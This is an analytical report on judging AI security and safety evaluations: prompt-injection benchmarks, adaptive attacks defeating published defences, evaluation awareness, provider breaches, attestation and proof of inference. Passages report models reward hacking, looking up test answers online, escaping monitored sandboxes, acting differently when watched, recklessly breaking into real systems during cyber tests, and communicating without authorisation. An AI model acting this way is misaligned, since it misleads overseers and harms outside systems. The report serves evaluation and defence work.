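Test cases that resemble one another are not independent. AgentDojo's first version has 629 security cases, which its developers made by pairing 97 user tasks with 27 attackers' goals. In the office setting, for example, they paired each of 40 user tasks with each of six goals. If no attack succeeds in any of the 629 cases, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5%. But if the agent's response depends only on the attacker's goal, the test contains only 27 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 10.5%. The right figure probably lies between these extremes.

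Repeated attempts can also be far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
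| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The 4.7% average probably combines situations where attacks succeed fairly often with others where they almost never do. Extra attempts add little in the second group. The formula therefore overstates how often blind repetition would succeed, but it may understate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure.

Customers' losses are also correlated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Even if the average attack success rate is as low as the test suggests, the successful attacks may all happen at once.

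### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks written against earlier systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Their automated methods proposed an attack, scored how close it came to its goal, and used the score to improve the next one. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

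Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The developers of MetaSecAlign reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and those of Data Sentinel reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks did much better:

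| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
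| Checks that rely on something the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules, while most of the others address prompt injection. The tests also differed between defences, so the table is not a ranking.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

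These rates do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, gave the automated search each filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. But a vendor that reports that 2% of attacks on a public list succeed has shown very little about how well its product resists attackers who study it first.

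In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, had reported a similar effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff used AgentDojo to test an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

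The testers developed these attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so the 81% does not merely reflect tuning to the tasks used for scoring. AISI recommends the same separation in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need detailed knowledge of a customer's software.

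CAISI also examined five attack goals separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to emailing the user's largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Attacks succeeded much more often for some goals than for others and would do very different amounts of damage, but the average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand.

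### Results from 2026

The largest recent test of this kind is a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, stresses that every model failed to resist at least one attack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

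To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and conceal this in its final message to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the message. An attack that stole data but left an obvious trace in the reply would therefore usually count as a failure. But the organisers also made the attacks easier by showing participants the conversation and telling them exactly what action to aim for.

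The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is reasonable for measuring how much effort an attacker needs, but readers need to know this before comparing their rates with another test's.

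The same model can score very differently in two tests by the same firm. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's competition and 4.7% of the time in the Gray Swan results that The Decoder reported. The competition counted all of the participants' failed attempts, while the other test used attacks described as "very strong".

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios:

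| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test.

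Fable 5.1's low rate is good evidence that it resists attacks that worked on other models, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against attackers who adapt to it. Gray Swan took the attacks from earlier competitions and chose those that worked on several models. Anthropic explains that models do worse on the benchmark if competitors had attacked them directly, because the attacks are often tailored to them, so it left such models out to make the comparison fairer. Every model in the table therefore faced attacks written for other models. CAISI's 11% also came from existing attacks, before its testers began to write new ones.

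The comparison with other companies is also weakened because Gray Swan may not have tested all the models with equivalent protections. It tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking filters but without its special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested rival models through their public interfaces, which may have had extra protections.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern, with success rates after 15 attempts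 of 4.1% for screen control and 0.3% for coding. The coding result is therefore a poor guide for a customer whose email agent clicks through web pages.

### How a score can mislead

The tested model may be an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during training. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated how well Claude Mythos 5.2 can help with AI research. Its published summary dates from November, but its observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. METR discloses this and directs readers to a later, fuller assessment. A vendor that quoted the result under the product's name alone would hide the fact that the test used an early snapshot. Anthropic states in its card for Fable 5.1 that its tests used the final version unless otherwise specified.

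Testers may also have switched the safeguards off. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. This shows something about what the model can do, but customers use the released model with its safeguards on. The model also refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs.

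A test with safeguards on can mislead a buyer who takes the score as a property of the model alone. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's filters sent 23% of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic published the results with and without this switch, which were almost the same. If it had published only the combined figure, readers could not have known which model was resisting the attacks.

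Just as weak attackers make a protection look strong, weak testing can make a dangerous ability look absent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a simulated cyberattack test by AISI in which a tenfold increase in the model's token budget improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI argues that such a score measures performance at that budget, not the limit of what the model can do.

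A model may also have seen the test before. If AgentDojo's public attacks are in its training data, it may have learned to recognise their wording without becoming better at resisting new ones. An agent with web access can look up answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman describe such cases for CAISI in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found three instances of GPT-5 using a solution from the internet.

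Models can also exploit faults in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's playbook describes how METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting those in which the model had exploited a shortcut. AISI uses a monitor to search its logs for cheating, but treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some cases.

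Reward hacking usually inflates a capability score, but similar faults can distort a security score. If the email vendor's scorer checks only for messages to one outside address, it will count the defence as successful even when the agent sends the data elsewhere. CAISI's staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's attack scenarios before using it. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because automated judges are as easy to fool as the models they evaluate.

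### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

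The 96% figure measures suspicion, not a change in behaviour. The same AISI research did find that models sometimes act differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. But a model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour. In an example from OpenAI's playbook, Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these cases, compared with none in matching cases without the threat, but it still answered almost every question correctly.

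Testers can't rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Searching the models' written output for phrases such as "this may be a test" would therefore have found fewer cases in the newer model, even though it was better at recognising tests.

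Anthropic also checks the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. A judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from the behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. This is a serious gap, because taking extra care during tests would make the model look safer than it is, while playing along with a scenario it thinks is fictional could make it look more dangerous.

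Comparing transcripts in which the model does and does not show signs of suspecting a test would only partly solve the problem, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways too. A clumsy planted instruction might alert the email agent to a test, whereas a criminal's well-made invoice would not. Realistic test emails would reduce this risk, and the vendor could check whether the agent resists obvious and realistic attacks equally well.

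### What a reader needs to check a score

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026 as guidance for outside evaluators, asks them to begin with the claim they want to support. To show what a system can do, they should use the setup in which it performs best. To compare systems, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To show that a safeguard works, they should use the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary the claim covers. A vendor that tests a safeguard only against simple prompts can therefore claim only that it resists prompts of that kind.

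The playbook uses "harness" for the software around the model, such as its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying, so OpenAI's harness is part of the system under test. It asks reports to disclose six things. The table sets them beside what Anthropic published about Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1:

| What OpenAI asks for | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| The claim | How often attackers can get the model to follow a planted instruction |
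| The content of the test | 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, with the kinds of harm the attackers sought |
| The system tested | The final version, with extended thinking and general filters on, and special protections against prompt injection off |
| The budget | Success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts |
| How testers drew out the result | Attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models |
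| Checks on validity | Left out models that competitors had attacked directly, and compared runs that did and did not switch to the older model |

This is enough for a reader to understand the score and find its main weakness, the lack of attacks designed for Fable 5.1, but not to repeat the test. For the original competition, Dziemian and colleagues released the testing software and 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen, but kept most of the attack texts private. They gave each company the attacks on its own models, gave the British and American institutes the full data, and offered to run the full benchmark on request. Withholding the other texts keeps effective attacks away from criminals and out of training data, but most outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's scoring.

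Many vendors publish much less, including most of those that Staufer and colleagues surveyed. AWS claims "99% accuracy" without explaining the figure. OpenAI's playbook doesn't require vendors to publish more. It is written for outside evaluators, allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, and doesn't settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

Its list also omits raw counts, which readers need to judge how precise a score is. Anthropic did publish them for Fable 5.1, reporting five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for such attacks could be as high as about 0.15%. But the runs used only 1,804 different attacks, so they were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

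## Evidence from systems in use: logs, incidents and cryptographic attestation

A test score describes the copy of the system that the testers ran, but customers use another copy on other machines, with settings that an employee may have changed since the test. Evidence from the running product can show whether the two copies match. It also reflects the behavior of real customers and attackers, which no test fully reproduces. But logs and incident reports contain only the failures that somebody noticed.

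### What a filter's log leaves out

Suppose the email vendor announces that its filter "stopped 2,000 attacks last month". The figure comes from the filter's log of flagged messages. Some of these may have been harmless newsletters, which staff can check by reading them. The log doesn't include the attacks that the filter missed. If the filter had stopped working halfway through the month, the count would have dropped, and the vendor might have thought there had been fewer attacks.

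Searching the unflagged mail for missed attacks is slow. If one unflagged email in 100,000 contains an attack, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The vendor would learn more by sending harmless attacks through the live product, using ordinary customer accounts, and counting how many the filter catches. Unlike the 300 emails in the harness, these attacks would also show whether the filter is switched on for those accounts.

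Reports on misuse are similarly incomplete. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people abused its Claude models. In it, Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. According to WDBO, the culprits included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists, and some wanted help with research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases are good evidence of what real attackers attempt, but they can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because nobody knows how many cases it missed.

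### 133 million exchanges without the filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that examine a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. In a risk report published in August 2026, it disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

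The cause was a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never received a record of dangerous requests. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic now thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these firms.

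Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic could have tested its classifiers and truthfully reported that they worked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a test for a later model. After retraining a classifier to permit more harmless biology, staff verified that it still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. This kind of test shows how the classifier handles the text it receives, but not which traffic reaches it. A reader who knew that the models had biological safeguards that did well in tests would naturally have assumed that the safeguards covered everyone.

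Anthropic made the same mistake. It did not consider the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, which it published in February 2026 while the gap was open, according to The Next Web. It rated the risk from its models as "very low" and has since corrected that rating to "low".

Because it had no logs of flagged traffic, Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message that a person had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised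 real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring, but it depends on how well the search worked. If Sonnet 5 missed a carefully worded conversation, staff would not have found it among the 62. The red-teaming transcripts also should have been reviewed more closely, since Anthropic believes an attacker could have got in by taking a red-teaming job. Even if none of the 30 transcripts that staff read was harmful, as many as 34 of the other 348 could be, at 95% confidence.

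Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. It could have found this one at any time in those eleven months by having an employee send a single harmful request through a contractor's account. The request would have reached the model without being checked by a classifier.

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a separate incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was accessible this way for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. A vendor that reports only its response time leaves out the period before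 detection, when the damage usually happens.

### Planted keys and bug bounties

Outsiders can plant tests in live systems too. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, such as keys to empty AWS accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any use meant that someone had read the prompt, and the team could tell which one. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that this method uncovered breaches at three providers. It also found that providers had in some cases ignored a "zero data retention" setting, under which they should not routinely store prompts and replies.

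Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that none of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the planted keys within hours. Before Dragos contacted them, all three companies could honestly have told customers that they knew of no such breach.

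OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, acted on the findings. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model. OpenRouter is also adapting the method to run such checks continuously. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

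The method can reveal that a provider broke a promise, but a clean result doesn't confirm that the provider kept it, because the experiment can't detect a thief who copies prompts to learn a company's plans and never uses the keys.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have a similar limitation. A valid report proves that a flaw exists, but a lack of reports means little unless skilled people had good reason to look and enough access to find something. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* describes a fairly strong bounty for Apple's AI servers, with prizes starting at $50,000. The bounty covers accidental disclosure of data, attacks through users' requests, and attacks by people with physical or internal access. Apple also released source code for some key components. If the email vendor offered only $100 for flaws in its website and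 excluded prompt injection, a year without reports would reveal nothing about its filter.

### Test environments connected to the internet

Test environments that operators believe are offline can have internet access. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from Anthropic, adds that other organisations ran the test environments. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal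 use of its most advanced agents.

A claim that a test ran in isolation needs its own evidence. Testers can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before they start, and check the network records afterwards. If the model can reach the outside network, it may look up answers, which would inflate its score.

Anthropic found that the models in the incidents discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A properly sealed harness could not have shown this, because its targets are simulated and a model that treats them as simulated is right.

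Someone also has to act on what the records show. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had received such a warning. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May but did not escalate the matter. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic from its test environments before 23 July.

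### How attestation works

A customer who relies on a vendor's logs has to trust the vendor to describe its own machines accurately. With attestation, the customer's software can check what a machine is running before it sends any data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes such a system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It works roughly as follows:

1. **Measure the software.** When a server starts, it computes a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Engineers call this a measurement.
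2. **Sign the measurement in hardware.** Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that creates and protects secret keys. It checks the software at start-up and provides the signed attestation, according to an extract from Apple's security guide on ConductAtlas.
3. **Publish the permitted versions.** Apple enters the measurement of each release in a public log. It can't remove an entry without others being able to detect this.
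4. **Refuse anything else.** The user's device encrypts the request, and makes the key available only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. A server with any other software can't read the request.

If the email vendor used this system, a customer's app could refuse to send the inbox to a server that lacked the filter. This would work only if the measurement included the filter and every setting that could switch it off. If a flag like the one at Anthropic lay outside the measured software, it could switch off the filter without the app detecting the change.

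The public log prevents the vendor from secretly running a different version for one customer, and it gives researchers a specific piece of software to examine. It doesn't show that a permitted version is any good.

Customers also have to trust whoever makes and sets up the hardware. Apple commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers, so its guarantee still depends partly on trusting the auditor. The hardware is also changing. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and Nvidia processors. A customer who knows only how Apple protects servers with a Secure Enclave would need to find out how attestation works on the new machines.

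### Breaches at attested services

Several smaller companies sell a similar service as "private inference" (inference means running a model to produce a reply). Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the customer's prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine, whose hardware signs a certificate of the code it is running. Auditors can compare the certificate with the public source code. Among larger companies, Anthropic has published research on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read users' data, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

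Two of the smaller companies were breached that autumn. One was Phala, which was apparently among the providers OpenRouter removed. Phala offers only private inference, but the server the attackers breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers also needed to get in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. Miller believes the protection would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Anthropic's classifiers similarly existed and could work, but were not active on the traffic that needed them.

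Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside a NEAR AI machine even though its protection was on. The company used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. One of SGLang's control routes can turn incoming data into running code, so operators should protect it with a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. The company's own proxy, the program that passes on outside requests, was supposed to block outsiders from these routes, but the attacker used a bug in it to reach them.

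NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched the server process customers' requests, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system. Attestation could correctly identify the software on the server, but that software was vulnerable. A measurement taken at start-up also doesn't include code that an attacker injects later.

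Because the code was public, outsiders had a chance to find the flaw first. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, noted as early as August that the control routes had no password. But it missed both the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

In four reviews since March, including one by Miller, volunteers also missed a weakness at Venice, which resells private inference. The key for encrypting the model's answers travels outside the protected part of the message, so an insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, which covered a shared component, and of no bug bounty that includes the services.

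Private-inference companies carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet one of them was apparently among the three providers OpenRouter removed. Three cases are too few to show that such companies are less secure than others. But buyers need to ask whether anyone competent has examined the attested code, and whether their own software will refuse a server that fails the attestation check.

### Proving which model answered

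Attestation requires trust in a chip, while cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics and can show that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that customers might want this proof because a service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the output, and the customer can't reliably tell from the text.

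Anthropic and its academic and industry partners built a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The provider can't change the weights later without making a new commitment. For each reply, it then creates a proof of a statement that is roughly

"I know weights w that match the commitment C, and running the model with w on prompt x gives reply y."

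The customer's software checks the proof using C, x and y. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a compact proof that the customer can check without exchanging further messages with the provider. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement, so a company can prove which model it used while keeping the model secret. The proof must also be complete, so that an honest provider can always convince the checker, and sound, so that a dishonest provider has almost no chance of passing off a false statement.

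Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team proved these properties of the protocol in Lean. The team also wrote a slow checking program in Lean as a reference and a faster one in C++ for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test proof. As with Cedar, the Lean results may not apply to the product, since Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that creates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

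The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the costs were:

| Step | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Provider, once per model | About 39 minutes; covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Download the commitment | Customer, once | 6.5 MB |
| Create a proof | Provider, for each request | About 9 seconds on one H100 graphics processor |
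| Download the proof | Customer, for each request | 18.78 MB |
| Check the proof | Customer, for each request | 17 to 21 seconds |

Overall, the provider needs about 72 times as much processor time to prove a reply as to run the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving the reply to every email would be too expensive, but a provider could prove a random sample. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of all replies, checking 100 random ones would expose this more than 99% of the time, as long as the provider couldn't know in advance which replies the customer would choose. Proving one reply in a hundred would still add roughly 70% to the computing bill.

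These costs are nonetheless much lower than earlier ones. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) describes the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Exact comparisons are difficult. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares one system that reported 53 tokens per second on an H100 with another that took 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. The systems ran different models on different hardware, so the ratio of their speeds doesn't measure progress. In August, outsiders also could not rerun the faster system's tests. Anthropic released FlashProve's code, so others can check its figures.

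Researchers have also developed checks that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* takes a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations. In its developers' tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker has to rerun the model to compare fingerprints, so the method doesn't suit customers of a company that keeps its weights secret. The tests also don't rule out that an attacker could design a change to escape detection.

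*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. In tests on two models, this cut the time to create a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The method is faster because it checks only a sample, so it is likely to catch a widespread fault but will almost certainly miss a single false entry among millions.

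### A valid proof of a harmful reply

Suppose the email vendor supplies a FlashProve proof with everything its model writes. The invoice with the white text arrives, and the model writes a command to forward the bank's messages to the criminal. The proof is valid because the vendor's model did produce that command from that input. Proof of inference doesn't check whether an output is harmful, so a dangerous model can satisfy it as easily as a safe one.

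The proof also covers only the calculation in its statement, so it doesn't show that the filter ran unless the vendor includes the filter in that calculation. Anthropic could have proved that the right model answered in all 133 million exchanges on its human-feedback platforms, even though the classifiers were missing.

Proof of inference is more useful when combined with a test. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, it could show an auditor or user whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. The evaluators would have to publish the commitment of the model they tested alongside its score. A customer could then check that each reply came from that model, but not that the model was running with the same prompts, tools and filters as in the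 test.

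## Testing by outside evaluators before release

Proof of inference can link a running model to an outside evaluation, but that evaluation may have been brief or covered an earlier version. Several leading developers let outsiders test their models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that the developers still control most of the process because they hold the models, logs and data that evaluators need. They largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results.

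### From contract to system card

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside evaluators and includes excerpts from its contracts. OpenAI gave more details about GPT-5 in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Together they show roughly how an engagement runs:

1. OpenAI and the evaluator agree on a risk to test, such as help with cyberattacks. The evaluator usually chooses its own methods.
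2. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI offers payment or free use of its models, which some evaluators decline. Payment never depends on the results.
3. OpenAI gives the evaluator access to an early checkpoint. For GPT-5, it also provided the final launch candidates. Evaluators of biological and cyber risks tested models with and without safeguards.
4. Some evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This may reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.
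5. The evaluator runs its tests. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access was between two and three weeks.
6. OpenAI reviews anything the evaluator wants to publish. It also shows the evaluator its own summary of the findings, so that the evaluator can correct factual errors.
7. The system card includes a summary or excerpts, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes in.

The contract makes the outputs of a non-public model confidential, along with any work an evaluator bases on them. A version counts as non-public if the public can't use it on the proposed publication date. Early checkpoints usually stay private after the finished model is released, so an evaluator that tested only a checkpoint would still need OpenAI's written approval to publish. Evaluators can avoid needing approval by repeating their tests on the released model.

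OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its refusals to those grounds. METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have all published their own reports after such a review, so OpenAI does give approval, but outsiders would probably never hear of a report it blocked.

### Who the evaluators are

OpenAI named nine outside evaluators of GPT-5 in the Future of Life Institute's survey:

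| Evaluator | What it tested |
|---|---|
| AISI (UK government) | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and ways past the safeguards |
| CAISI (US government) | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards |
| METR | Automating AI research, spreading without permission, and sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions |
| SecureBio | Biological risks |
| Irregular, then called Pattern Labs | Evading detection, attacking networks, and finding and exploiting software flaws |
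| Gray Swan | Prompt injection, and jailbreaks for help with biological weapons |
| FAR.AI | Jailbreaks, including biological ones |
| Microsoft's AI Red Team | Severe harms, offensive content and psychological harm |

These evaluators differ in their independence. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells products built on OpenAI's models, so it gains from a good result. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves "third-party" for independent evaluation and calls contracted work "second-party", which includes work by evaluators that OpenAI hires.

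Outside evaluations are a minority of those that vendors report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

Government testers don't depend on vendors' fees, but they may disclose even less. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the US government uses an unpublished framework to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records, which Marcus considers a very partial disclosure. If a vendor advertised clearance under this framework, buyers couldn't read the criteria behind it.

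The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) answers to the country's industry ministry. It invites companies to register their models for testing, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

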